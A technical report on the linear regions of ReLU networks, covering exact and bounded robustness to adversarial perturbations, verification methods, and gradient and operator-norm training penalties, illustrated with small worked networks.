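# Robustness of ReLU networks within and across linear regions, and training penalties that enlarge the regions

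## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units, or neurons, apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's other operations are addition and multiplication by fixed weights, so it computes a continuous function made of flat pieces. It divides its input space into polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons, and computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each one. These polytopes are the network's linear regions.

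Linear regions matter for robustness, that is, for whether a small change to an input can change the class the network assigns to it. For an affine function, this can be determined exactly with one division, but for a whole ReLU network it is computationally hard. Some researchers have tried to make the problem more like the affine case by training networks to have large regions around the data and by searching outward from one region to the next. Others compute bounds on the network's output over all the regions at once instead of working with exact regions.

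### Adversarial perturbations and the norms that measure them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported that image classifiers change their answer after alterations too faint for a person to notice. The paper called the altered inputs adversarial examples. To find one for an image x, the researchers searched for the shortest vector r such that x + r receives a chosen wrong label and every pixel stays within its legal range. They could solve this optimization problem only approximately, but they still found an adversarial example for every sample they tried. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced its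 accuracy to zero.

The size of a perturbation δ is usually measured by a p-norm, ‖δ‖_p, which is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^p over its coordinates δ₁, …, δₙ. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the 2-norm is Euclidean length, and the infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. All points within distance ε of x form the p-norm ball of radius ε around x. In two dimensions, this ball is a diamond for p = 1, a disc for p = 2 and a square for p = ∞. A statement about robustness is hard to interpret unless both the norm and the radius are specified.

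A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The score gap is the correct class's score minus a competing class's score. The classifier is robust at x, for a given norm and radius, if every score gap stays positive throughout the ball of that radius around x. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, so the distance from a correctly classified input to this boundary measures how robust the classifier is at that input.

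### From activation pattern to affine map

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU to each coordinate of the result. For a given network input x, a hidden neuron is on if its value before the ReLU is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern at x is the list of these states for all hidden neurons.

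For a neuron that is on, ReLU multiplies by 1. For a neuron that is off, it multiplies by 0. So for any input z with the same activation pattern as x, one can replace the ReLUs of a layer by a diagonal matrix Σ with ones for the neurons that are on and zeros for the others. What remains is a chain of affine maps, and a chain of affine maps collapses into one:

- The inputs to the first layer's neurons are W₁z + b₁.
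- The inputs to the second layer's neurons are W₂Σ₁(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, which is V₂z + a₂ with V₂ = W₂Σ₁W₁ and a₂ = W₂Σ₁b₁ + b₂.
- In general, if the inputs to one layer are Vz + a and its states are Σ, the inputs to the next layer are V′z + a′, with V′ = W′ΣV and a′ = W′Σa + b′.

The output scores have the same form, given by the last V and a in the chain. Each row of V is the gradient of one neuron's input with respect to the network's input. This notation comes from Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. They point out that a forward pass is enough to compute all these matrices and call the overhead small, which is fair for the modest networks they trained. But V has one column for every input coordinate, and Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), who wanted to handle full-size photographs, treat the same computation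 as a serious obstacle in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*.

The affine formula holds only while the pattern does, and the pattern itself comes down to a set of linear inequalities. Suppose a neuron's input is w·z + c, where w is its row of V and c its entry of a. If the neuron is on at x, it stays on where w·z + c > 0; if it is off, it stays off where w·z + c ≤ 0. Either condition picks out one side of a hyperplane. A network with N hidden neurons gives N such half-spaces, and their intersection is the linear region that contains x. An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so if two inputs share an activation pattern, every point on the straight line between them shares it too. (Some regions stretch to infinity, which makes them polyhedra in strict usage. The robustness literature says polytope all the same.)

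The formula for a deep neuron's input assumes the states of the neurons before it. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use induction on the layers to show that this is not circular. The first layer's inputs are affine everywhere, so its inequalities don't depend on the states of other neurons. Wherever those inequalities hold, the formulas for the second layer are correct, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

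A small network from the same work illustrates the effect of depth. It has two inputs x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases, and it computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Its six neurons have 64 possible combinations of on and off, but only seven occur. Two of these occur only along half-lines, so the network has five regions with nonzero area. One neuron in the second layer has the input −ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), which is zero along y = 0 in the left half of the plane and along y = x in the upper right. Its boundary bends at the origin, where neurons in the first layer switch. In *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) accordingly construct the regions by successive subdivision: the first layer divides the input space, and later neurons divide the resulting pieces. They also note that every region is a cone when a network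 has no biases. In this example, the five regions are wedges that meet at the origin.

Three of those five wedges compute the same function, −y. A neuron can therefore switch without changing the network's output near that point, which is why the literature disagrees on what a linear region is. Stargalla and colleagues count six non-equivalent definitions. Some authors merge neighbouring polytopes that share an affine function, and Lee and colleagues call the merged set a complete linear region. In this report, a linear region is a polytope on which every hidden neuron keeps its state, and a region boundary is a surface on which some hidden neuron's input is zero. This definition is conservative because the affine function cannot change within a region, though it may stay the same across a boundary.

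Listing all the regions of a large network is infeasible. N neurons allow up to 2^N activation patterns, and Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer, which rules out an efficient algorithm under standard assumptions. Finding the region around one input requires only the matrices above, so methods that use regions start from a data point and work outward.

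### The distance to a hyperplane

Every face of a linear region, and every piece of the decision boundary inside a region, lies on a hyperplane w·z + b = 0. We need the p-norm distance from a point x to such a hyperplane.

Hölder's inequality gives the answer. It states that |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1; the q-norm is then the dual norm of the p-norm. Let x + δ be any point on the hyperplane. Then w·(x + δ) + b = 0, so w·δ = −(w·x + b). Put this into the inequality and divide:

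‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

No point of the hyperplane is closer than that. For every p there is also a δ for which Hölder's inequality becomes an equality, so the bound is the exact distance. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, had already used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. Three cases cover nearly all of the work on robustness:

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm | Perturbation that changes w·x fastest |
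|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinity | spend everything on the coordinate with the largest weight |
| 2 | 2 | move along w |
| infinity | 1 | move every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction of its weight's sign |

The linear score 6 − x₁ − 4x₂ equals 6 at the origin. Its gradient is (−1, −4), whose infinity, 2- and 1-norms are 4, √17 and 5. The distance from the origin to the line where the score is zero is 6/4 = 1.5 in the 1-norm, 6/√17 ≈ 1.46 in the 2-norm and 6/5 = 1.2 in the infinity norm. The nearest point in the infinity norm is (1.2, 1.2), which is on the line because 1.2 + 4 × 1.2 = 6.

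For a linear classifier this settles the matter. Let class s have the score w_s·x + b_s and let c be the class with the highest score at x. The gap between c and s is itself a linear score with weights w_c − w_s, so the smallest perturbation that brings x to the decision boundary has the norm

min over s ≠ c of [(w_c − w_s)·x + b_c − b_s] / ‖w_c − w_s‖_q.

The formula allows perturbed inputs to take any value. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the true distance is at least as large, and it can be found by solving a simple convex problem.

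The dual norm also explains why a classifier can be both accurate and fragile. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed that if n weights have average magnitude m, changing every coordinate by ε can move the score by εmn, while the infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell threes from sevens on MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that hurt it. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they, too, are too linear. Linear regions make this claim precise for ReLU networks, since the network is exactly affine inside each region and the formula above holds as long as the perturbation stays there.

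### An example with four regions

A network small enough to check by hand will be useful from here on. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂ − 1). There are two classes, and the score gap between the correct class and the other is

g = 2 − ReLU(x₁) − 4 ReLU(x₂ − 1).

The first neuron switches on the line x₁ = 0 and the second on the line x₂ = 1. With only one hidden layer, neither line bends, and together they cut the plane into four regions:

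| Linear region | ReLU(x₁) | ReLU(x₂ − 1) | Score gap g on the region | Gradient of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 1 | off | off | 2 | (0, 0) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 1 | on | off | 2 − x₁ | (−1, 0) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 1 | off | on | 6 − 4x₂ | (0, −4) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 1 | on | on | 6 − x₁ − 4x₂ | (−1, −4) |

The matrix recipe gives the same rows. W₁ is the identity matrix, b₁ = (0, −1), W₂ = (−1, −4) and b₂ = 2. With both neurons on, Σ₁ is also the identity, so V₂ = (−1, −4) and a₂ = 4 + 2 = 6. With only the first neuron on, multiplying by Σ₁ sets the second entry of W₂ to zero, so V₂ = (−1, 0) and a₂ = 2.

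The decision boundary, where g = 0, has three straight pieces. It runs up the line x₁ = 2 to (2, 1), crosses the upper right region to (0, 1.5), and continues left along x₂ = 1.5. It does not enter the lower left region, because g equals 2 everywhere there. The network correctly classifies every point below and to the left of the boundary.

### Bounds on robust test error

Nobody can draw the decision boundary of a real network, so researchers measure robustness over a test set. Robust test error at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies, either unperturbed or after some perturbation of norm at most ε. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so papers report a lower bound and an upper bound.

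The lower number comes from an attack, a search for harmful perturbations. The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and moves the result back into the ball whenever it leaves. A successful attack proves that the input counts as an error, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the input is robust, since a better attack might have succeeded. The upper number comes from a verifier, a program that searches for a proof that no harmful perturbation exists. The share of inputs for which it finds no proof is the certified robust error.

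The lower and upper bounds on robust test error can be very far apart. Croce and colleagues evaluated convolutional networks on MNIST for perturbations of infinity norm 0.1. One network, trained adversarially (on attacked inputs), had a robust test error somewhere between 3.0% and 100%. For another, trained with a certifiable loss, both bounds were 4.4%. The first network may well have been more robust, but no one could show that it was.

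The two main kinds of verifier use mixed-integer programming and linear relaxation. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the network as linear constraints with one zero-or-one variable for each unstable neuron (a neuron that can switch somewhere within the ball). A solver then searches the combinations of these variables until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. This method is exact if it has time to finish. Tjeng and colleagues used it to determine that an MNIST classifier's robust test error at radius 0.1 is 4.38%. They found an adversarial example for each input in that 4.38% and proved that the classifier is robust on the rest. Linear relaxation instead replaces each unstable ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds. It quickly gives a guaranteed minimum for the score gap, but that minimum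 may be too low to prove robustness. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) present linear relaxation methods in a common framework in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

Current tools combine the two approaches. α,β-CROWN won the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It propagates linear bounds, splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

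### Which architectures have linear regions

The same geometry applies to many networks other than plain stacks of ReLU layers. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope α instead of zero, so the only change is that α replaces the zeros in Σ. Convolutions and average-pooling are linear maps, and batch normalization is a fixed affine map after training. A residual connection adds an earlier layer's output to a later one, and the sum of two functions that are affine on a region is also affine on it. Max-pooling outputs the largest of several numbers. It is affine as long as the same number stays largest, so the pattern must also record which number that is, which adds some inequalities. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the regions are convex for any continuous piecewise linear activation function.

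Networks with smooth activation functions generally do not have linear regions. GELU, which multiplies its input by the Gaussian distribution function at that input, is curved, so a network of GELUs is generally not exactly affine on any polytope. Softmax attention, the core of the transformer, is not affine even when all on and off states are fixed, because it exponentiates and normalizes products of input-dependent quantities, then multiplies the result by more such quantities. For these networks, the local gradient gives only an approximation, even in a very small ball around the input. Relaxation extends to them more easily because it needs only linear bounds above and below each operation. Kaulen and colleagues list transformers and functions such as tanh and the sigmoid among those that α,β-CROWN supports. A softmax that only turns the final scores into probabilities preserves their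 order, so it does not change the decision boundary.

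## The exact robustness condition inside one linear region

Croce and colleagues extended the distance formula for linear classifiers to ReLU networks. Their theorem compares two distances, both computed from the local matrices at the input x.

The region distance, d_B, is the distance from x to the nearest boundary of its linear region. Write the input of hidden neuron j on that region as v_j·z + a_j, with v_j its row of V and a_j its entry of a. The distance formula then gives

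d_B(x) = min over all hidden neurons j of |v_j·x + a_j| / ‖v_j‖_q.

The decision distance, d_D, is the distance from x to the decision boundary that the local affine function predicts. Let x be correctly classified, let c be its class, and let g_s be the score gap between c and another class s. Then

d_D(x) = min over s ≠ c of g_s(x) / ‖∇g_s(x)‖_q.

A neuron whose input has zero gradient cannot switch in the region, and a positive gap with zero gradient cannot close there. In both cases, the distance to the corresponding boundary counts as infinite.

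### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that x does not lie exactly on a region boundary, and count a tie between two classes as a change of class. The theorem has two cases:

- If d_D(x) ≤ d_B(x), then d_D(x) is exactly the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
- If d_B(x) < d_D(x), then d_B(x) is a lower bound on that norm.

The proof first shows that the ball of radius d_B around x lies inside the region. Any point outside the region violates at least one of the region's inequalities, so the line segment from x to that point crosses the corresponding hyperplane. That hyperplane is at least d_B from x, and the point is farther away still. The network therefore agrees with its local affine function on the whole ball.

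If d_B < d_D, the local affine function has no tie within distance d_B of x. The network agrees with it there, so the class cannot change within that distance. If d_D ≤ d_B, the nearest tie of the local affine function is at distance d_D, inside the ball of radius d_B, where the network has the same scores. The network therefore has a tie at that point too. It has no closer tie, because any closer tie would also be a tie of the affine function.

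The formula for d_B takes a minimum over every hidden neuron, and the nearest hyperplane always touches the region. Let z be its closest point to x. If another hyperplane separated z from x, the line from x to z would cross it at a distance less than d_B, which is impossible. So z satisfies all the other inequalities and lies on the region's boundary. Many of the other hyperplanes may never touch the region, because other faces can cut it off before it reaches them. For a neuron in a deep layer, the distant part of such a hyperplane may not even be where the neuron switches, since the expression v_j·z + a_j is correct only on the region.

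That boundary may be harmless. In the network from the previous section that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), the point (2, 0.1) is only 0.1 away from the region boundary y = 0. But the network computes −y on both sides of that boundary, and continues to do so up to the line y = x, about 1.34 away in the 2-norm. d_B is smaller than necessary whenever neighbouring regions share an affine function in this way, or when the function changes but the class does not.

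In the four-region network, only the first neuron is on at (1.5, 0.2). The score gap there is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and its gradient is (−1, 0), of length 1, so d_D = 0.5. The region boundaries x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 are at distances 1.5 and 0.8, so d_B = 0.8. Since d_D is less than d_B, the smallest adversarial perturbation has a 2-norm of exactly 0.5 and moves the point to (2, 0.2). The relevant gradients all lie along an axis, so this distance is the same in every p-norm. At (0.2, 0.2), in the same region, d_D is 1.8 but d_B is only 0.2, so the theorem guarantees robustness up to 0.2 but doesn't determine the exact distance to the nearest adversarial point.

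Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, restate the theorem to cover misclassified inputs too. They always measure the gap from the correct class, so d_D is negative for these inputs, and they set the robustness there to zero.

Ordinary training seldom produces the exact case. Croce and colleagues checked for it in the 2-norm on images of handwritten digits, clothing and German traffic signs. It occurred for 1.12% of the test images in one fully connected traffic-sign network, less than 0.4% in the other fully connected networks, and none in the convolutional ones. When they trained a fully connected network with MMR, their penalty on small region and decision distances, it occurred for 12,596 of the 12,630 traffic-sign test images.

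Knowing the exact minimum perturbation for so many images made it possible to evaluate the Carlini–Wagner attack, which many researchers then considered the best for the 2-norm. The attack searches for a short adversarial perturbation by numerical optimization. It did well on most images, but for 2,330 of them its perturbation was at least 10% longer than the true minimum, and the largest excess was 235%. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while the region method took 1,701.

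### The condition for a fixed radius

Robust test error refers to a fixed radius ε. Suppose that the ball of radius ε around x lies inside the region, which means that ε ≤ d_B(x). Every score gap is affine on this ball:

g_s(x + δ) = g_s(x) + ∇g_s(x)·δ.

By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of norm at most ε can lower the gap by at most ε‖∇g_s(x)‖_q, and some perturbation achieves this. The classifier is therefore robust on the ball exactly when

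g_s(x) > ε‖∇g_s(x)‖_q for every class s ≠ c.

The condition is exact for any number of classes because closing a single gap is enough to change the class, even though each gap may have a different worst perturbation. At (1.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.4, the smallest gap on the ball is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the decision is robust. With ε = 0.6, the ball still fits in the region, but the smallest gap is −0.1, so the decision is not robust.

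The condition uses the gradient of the gap between the two scores. Adding the dual norms of the scores' individual gradients instead gives a weaker guarantee, because the gap between two steep scores barely changes when they rise and fall together.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had already proved a more general guarantee for classifiers with continuously differentiable scores. For a radius R, the guarantee uses the largest value of ‖∇g_s(y)‖_q over all points y within distance R of x. The change in the gap along a straight path is the integral of its gradient along that path, so no perturbation can close the gap if its norm is less than R and also less than g_s(x) divided by that largest value. The same argument works for a ReLU network with R = d_B. The gradient is constant on that ball, so the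 guarantee becomes the smaller of d_B and d_D, which is the lower bound in the region theorem. A larger R requires bounding the gradient over points where it varies.

Hein and Andriushchenko did this for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and a smooth approximation of ReLU. They compared the result with a simpler method that uses one gradient bound for the entire input space. On average, the global bound guaranteed a radius between 0.13 and 0.69 times that of the local bound, depending on the dataset and training method. They point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant around each class and changes sharply in between. A global bound reflects these sharp changes even if no data lie there.

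### Limits on pixel values

When pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the distance that matters is the one from x to the part of a hyperplane that lies inside the box of permitted inputs. This constrained distance has no closed formula, but Hein and Andriushchenko reduce the problem to a search over a single number and solve it in time proportional to d log d for d pixels. The method depends on the norm:

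- For the 2-norm, start at x and move straight towards the hyperplane. When a coordinate reaches its limit, hold it there and let the others continue.
- For the infinity norm, move all coordinates with nonzero weight at the same speed, and again hold each one at its limit.
- For the 1-norm, move only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. If it reaches its limit first, go on to the coordinate with the next largest.

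In the previous section, the hyperplane 6 − x₁ − 4x₂ = 0 was at distance 1.2 from the origin in the infinity norm, and its nearest point was (1.2, 1.2). Suppose x₁ must lie between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1.1. Then 4x₂ is at most 4.4, so x₁ must be at least 1.6 to reach the hyperplane, and the distance grows to 1.6. If both coordinates must lie between 0 and 1, x₁ + 4x₂ cannot exceed 5, so the hyperplane does not intersect the box and no permitted perturbation reaches it.

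A certificate can ignore a hyperplane that does not intersect the box. An attack that moves towards such a hyperplane still needs a target point, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses the corner of the box closest to the hyperplane.

The region theorem still holds when constrained distances replace both d_B and d_D. A straight line between two permitted inputs stays in the box, so the same proof works. Croce and colleagues report that the constraints raised their lower bounds by 20% on average, which was sometimes enough to turn a lower bound into an exact answer. They rarely had to solve many constrained problems, because they computed the constrained distances in increasing order of the ordinary ones and stopped once the smallest constrained distance found was below the next ordinary distance.

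### The worst-case loss inside a region

Adversarial training tries to minimize the largest loss that any perturbation in the ball can cause. If the ball lies inside one region and there are only two classes, this loss has an exact formula. Let the loss be φ(g), where g is the score gap and φ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−g)). The loss is largest where the gap is smallest, so

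max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of φ(g(x + δ)) = φ(g(x) − ε‖∇g(x)‖_q).

Training against the worst perturbation is therefore the same as ordinary training with a gradient penalty subtracted from the score gap. Because the penalty is inside the loss, its effect depends on how steep the loss is. At (1.5, 0.2), with ε = 0.4, the logistic loss rises from 0.474 to 0.644. If the gap were 5 and had the same gradient, the loss would rise by only about 0.003. The penalty matters most for inputs that the network misclassifies or classifies correctly by only a small gap. Its effect also varies because ‖∇g‖_q, which is the same for all inputs in a linear classifier, can change from region to region in a ReLU network.

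With more than two classes the formula becomes an upper bound. Hein and Andriushchenko write cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, in terms of score gaps:

log(1 + Σ over s ≠ c of e^(−g_s)).

Subtracting ε‖∇g_s‖_q from every gap gives a loss at least as large as the true worst-case loss. It may be larger because a perturbation that narrows one gap may widen another. Suppose two rival classes both have gaps of 1, with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and ε = 0.5. Moving left narrows the first gap and widens the second, and moving right does the reverse. The loss is 0.551 without a perturbation and at most 0.604 with one. Lowering both gaps at once gives 0.794, which overstates the possible increase more than fourfold.

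### The first-order gradient penalty

A simpler penalty comes from expanding the loss itself. For a small perturbation, the loss L at x + δ is approximately L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ. The largest value of the second term on the ball is ε‖∇L(x)‖_q, which gives the objective

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖_q.

With two classes, the chain rule turns the added term into ε|φ′(g)|‖∇g‖_q. Expanding the exact formula to first order in ε gives the same term. The two objectives differ even inside a region, because the loss is curved although the gap is affine. For the logistic loss, the expansion always underestimates the worst-case loss. In the example at (1.5, 0.2), it gives 0.625, while the true value is 0.644.

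In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues used this expansion to connect several older methods. If half the training loss comes from original inputs and half from inputs attacked with the best first-order perturbation, then to first order the objective is the ordinary loss plus (ε/2)‖∇L‖_q. For attacks bounded in the 2-norm, this is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalization. For attacks bounded in the infinity norm, the penalty is on the 1-norm of the gradient, and the attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which shifts every pixel by the same magnitude. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the expansion is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations, but in their experiments the first-order term dominated, and the penalty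 also helped against attacks that take many steps.

The expansion keeps the network fixed as ε shrinks, but training would produce a different network for each ε. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, address this for two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. To the ordinary loss they add the average amount by which the output can move in the wrong direction within the ball, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, this objective is the same as adversarial training for the absolute-error loss and suitable classes of functions, and otherwise it is closely related.

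They then let the numbers of training points and neurons grow while ε and the weight-decay coefficient shrink at matching rates, for example with n training points, n neurons and ε = n^(−1/3). They prove that some subsequence of the best networks converges to a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest weighted sum of the average dual norm of the gradient and a measure of complexity. The proof does not require each ball to fit inside one region, but the result holds only in the limit and gives no guarantee at any particular radius.

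The gradient penalty has had mixed results. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an image transformer with smooth activation functions on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and penalized the 1-norm of the loss gradient only at unperturbed images. The network correctly classified 51.6% of test images under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at a radius of 4/255 in the infinity norm. Adversarial training reached 56.1% but took about 1.6 times as much computation.

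On ResNet-50, a convolutional network with ReLUs, the same penalty sharply reduced accuracy on unperturbed images and hardly improved robustness. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with GELUs and retrained the network, the penalty did about as well as adversarial training. They conclude that the method depends on smooth activation functions. This fits the geometry of linear regions, because the gradient of a ReLU network at x contains no information about how close the next region is or how steep the function is there.

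### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove an equivalence for networks with any number of classes, but for a different loss. Their attack looks for the perturbation that changes the vector of scores f(x) the most, whether or not the change favours a wrong class. The training objective is

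L(x) + λ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_r,

where λ sets the weight of the second term and r is the norm on the scores. (Roth and colleagues call this norm q, a letter already in use here for the dual norm.) Let J be the Jacobian at x, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the scores. If the ball lies inside one region, f(x + δ) − f(x) equals Jδ, and the maximum is ε times the operator norm

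‖J‖_{p,r} = max over ‖v‖_p = 1 of ‖Jv‖_r.

When p and r are both 2, this is the largest singular value of J. When r is infinity, it is the largest dual norm among the gradients of the individual scores.

The theorem goes further and shows that the attack and a standard algorithm for the operator norm perform the same steps. The attack is projected gradient ascent, which is PGD as described earlier, with p and r each equal to 1, 2 or infinity and with a step size that tends to infinity. Each round works as follows:

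1. Run the network on the perturbed input x + εv and record how much the scores have changed. Inside the region, the change is εJv.
2. Find the direction u in which a further change of the scores would increase their r-norm fastest.
3. Pass u backwards through the network, which multiplies it by the transpose of J, and choose the new v as the unit vector in the p-norm that fits the result best.
4. Take the step and project back into the ball. Because the step is infinitely large, the old perturbation no longer matters, and the new one is ε times the new v.

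These are the steps of the power method, a classical way to find a matrix's largest singular value, generalized to other norms. Steps 1 and 3 both depend on the restriction to one region. In step 1, the change equals εJv only if the network is affine between x and the perturbed input. In step 3, the backward pass uses the Jacobian at the perturbed input, which must equal the Jacobian at x. The equivalence does not guarantee that either procedure finds the true maximum. For some pairs of norms, such as p = ∞ with r = 2, computing the operator norm is NP-hard.

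The theorem does not cover cross-entropy loss. With that loss, the direction u is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so the attack pushes the network toward a wrong classification rather than the largest change in output. The operator norm also penalizes changes that affect all scores equally, even though these cannot alter the class.

Roth and colleagues argue that their result explains why gradient penalties protect poorly against attacks with many steps, because one backward pass does not usually find the direction in which the scores change most. This can be only part of the explanation, since with two classes there is a single gap, and inside a region one backward pass gives its worst direction exactly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later succeeded with smooth networks, which also suggests that a single pass can give good results with many classes.

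Roth and colleagues ran experiments well beyond the theorem's conditions. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, with radii of 1.75 in the 2-norm and 8/255 in the infinity norm. Their adversarial training used cross-entropy and ten steps, each one fifth of the radius. Even so, the network trained with the largest-singular-value penalty was about as robust to attacks as the adversarially trained one. Their accuracies on unperturbed images were similar, at 84.6% and 83.6%, compared with 93.5% after ordinary training. Penalizing the singular values of the weight matrices, which ignores the data, brought almost no robustness.

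To see why the correspondence held at these radii, they measured how far the last hidden layer departed from its linear approximation at x as the perturbation grew. In the adversarially trained network and the penalized network, the departure stayed small up to about the training radius, even though the perturbations crossed region boundaries. Both networks also kept more neurons in the same state when noise was added to a test image. Neither method had this effect around random points far from the data.

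These measurements cover only random directions and directions found by an attack, so they support an approximate equivalence but do not prove it for the whole ball. Roth and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to perturbations that switch neurons. They expect extending it to be difficult because the effect of a switch on the Jacobian depends on the activation pattern at x and on the exact weights and biases.

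## What goes wrong when a perturbation crosses a region boundary

Once a perturbation crosses a region boundary, the local formula can be wrong in either direction. The four-region network from the first section, with the score gap g = 2 − ReLU(x₁) − 4 ReLU(x₂ − 1), shows both errors.

### Predicted distances that are too long or too short

At (1, 0.5) only the first neuron is on. The gap is 1 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so the local affine function predicts a tie at (2, 0.5), at distance d_D = 1. The nearest region boundary is the line x₂ = 1, at distance d_B = 0.5. Since d_B is smaller than d_D, the region theorem guarantees robustness up to distance 0.5 but doesn't establish whether the network is robust beyond it.

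The nearest tie in fact lies across the line x₂ = 1, where the gap is 6 − x₁ − 4x₂. At (1, 0.5) this expression has the value 3, and its gradient has length √17. The true 2-norm distance is therefore 3/√17, about 0.73, and the prediction is too long by more than a third. Other norms give the same pattern:

| Norm | d_B | d_D | True distance | Nearest tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | (1, 1.25) |
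| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | (1.18, 1.21) |
| infinity | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | (1.6, 1.1) |

The condition for a fixed radius fails in the same way. For ε = 0.7 in the infinity norm, it gives a smallest gap of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, but the ball contains the point (1.7, 1.2), where the gap is 2 − 1.7 − 0.8 = −0.5. The formula 1 − ε gives the correct smallest gap on the ball up to ε = 0.5. Beyond that radius, the second neuron can switch on, and the smallest gap becomes 3 − 5ε, which falls five times as fast.

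No other formula based on the same local quantities would avoid the error, because these quantities don't determine the true distance. If we replace the weight 4 in the network with any positive number k, the gap, its gradient, d_B and d_D at (1, 0.5) all stay the same, but the true 2-norm distance can change. It is 1 for every k up to 4/3, 0.73 for k = 4 and 0.51 for k = 100, and it approaches d_B = 0.5 as k grows. The theorem's lower bound is therefore the best that anyone can prove from these quantities alone.

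At (−0.5, 0.5) both neurons are off, so the local function is constant. It has no tie, and the predicted distance is therefore infinite. The true 2-norm distance is 1, because the nearest tie is directly above, at (−0.5, 1.5). The path to it crosses the region boundary x₂ = 1 halfway, and the gap falls from 2 to 0 over the second half.

The opposite error can occur with just one input and one neuron. Let the gap be g(t) = 0.2 + ReLU(t) and start at t = 1, where the gap is 1.2 and the slope is 1. The local linear function predicts a tie at t = −0.2, a distance of 1.2. But the neuron switches off at t = 0 and the gap stays at 0.2 for all smaller t, so no perturbation changes the decision. A verifier that relied on the local formula would reject this robust input, as well as accept the vulnerable one at (1, 0.5).

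### Small gradients that mislead training and attacks

The second kind of mistake matters more for training, because an optimizer can produce it. At a training point at (−0.5, 0.5), a penalty on the gradient is zero for every value of k, and the ordinary loss does not depend on k either. If k rises from 4 to 400, the distance from the point to the decision boundary shrinks from 1 to 0.505, but neither term of the training objective changes. Only a training point with x₂ > 1 could counteract this increase. A gradient penalty at the data points can therefore leave steep regions right next to them.

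Enlarging the regions is not enough to make a network robust. Lee and colleagues distinguish a gradient's stability from its size, since a gradient can stay the same over a wide area and still be large. A linear classifier is the extreme case. Its single region covers the whole input space, yet it can be as fragile as the logistic regression model of Goodfellow and colleagues. A useful guarantee requires the input to be far from both the boundary of its region and the decision boundary.

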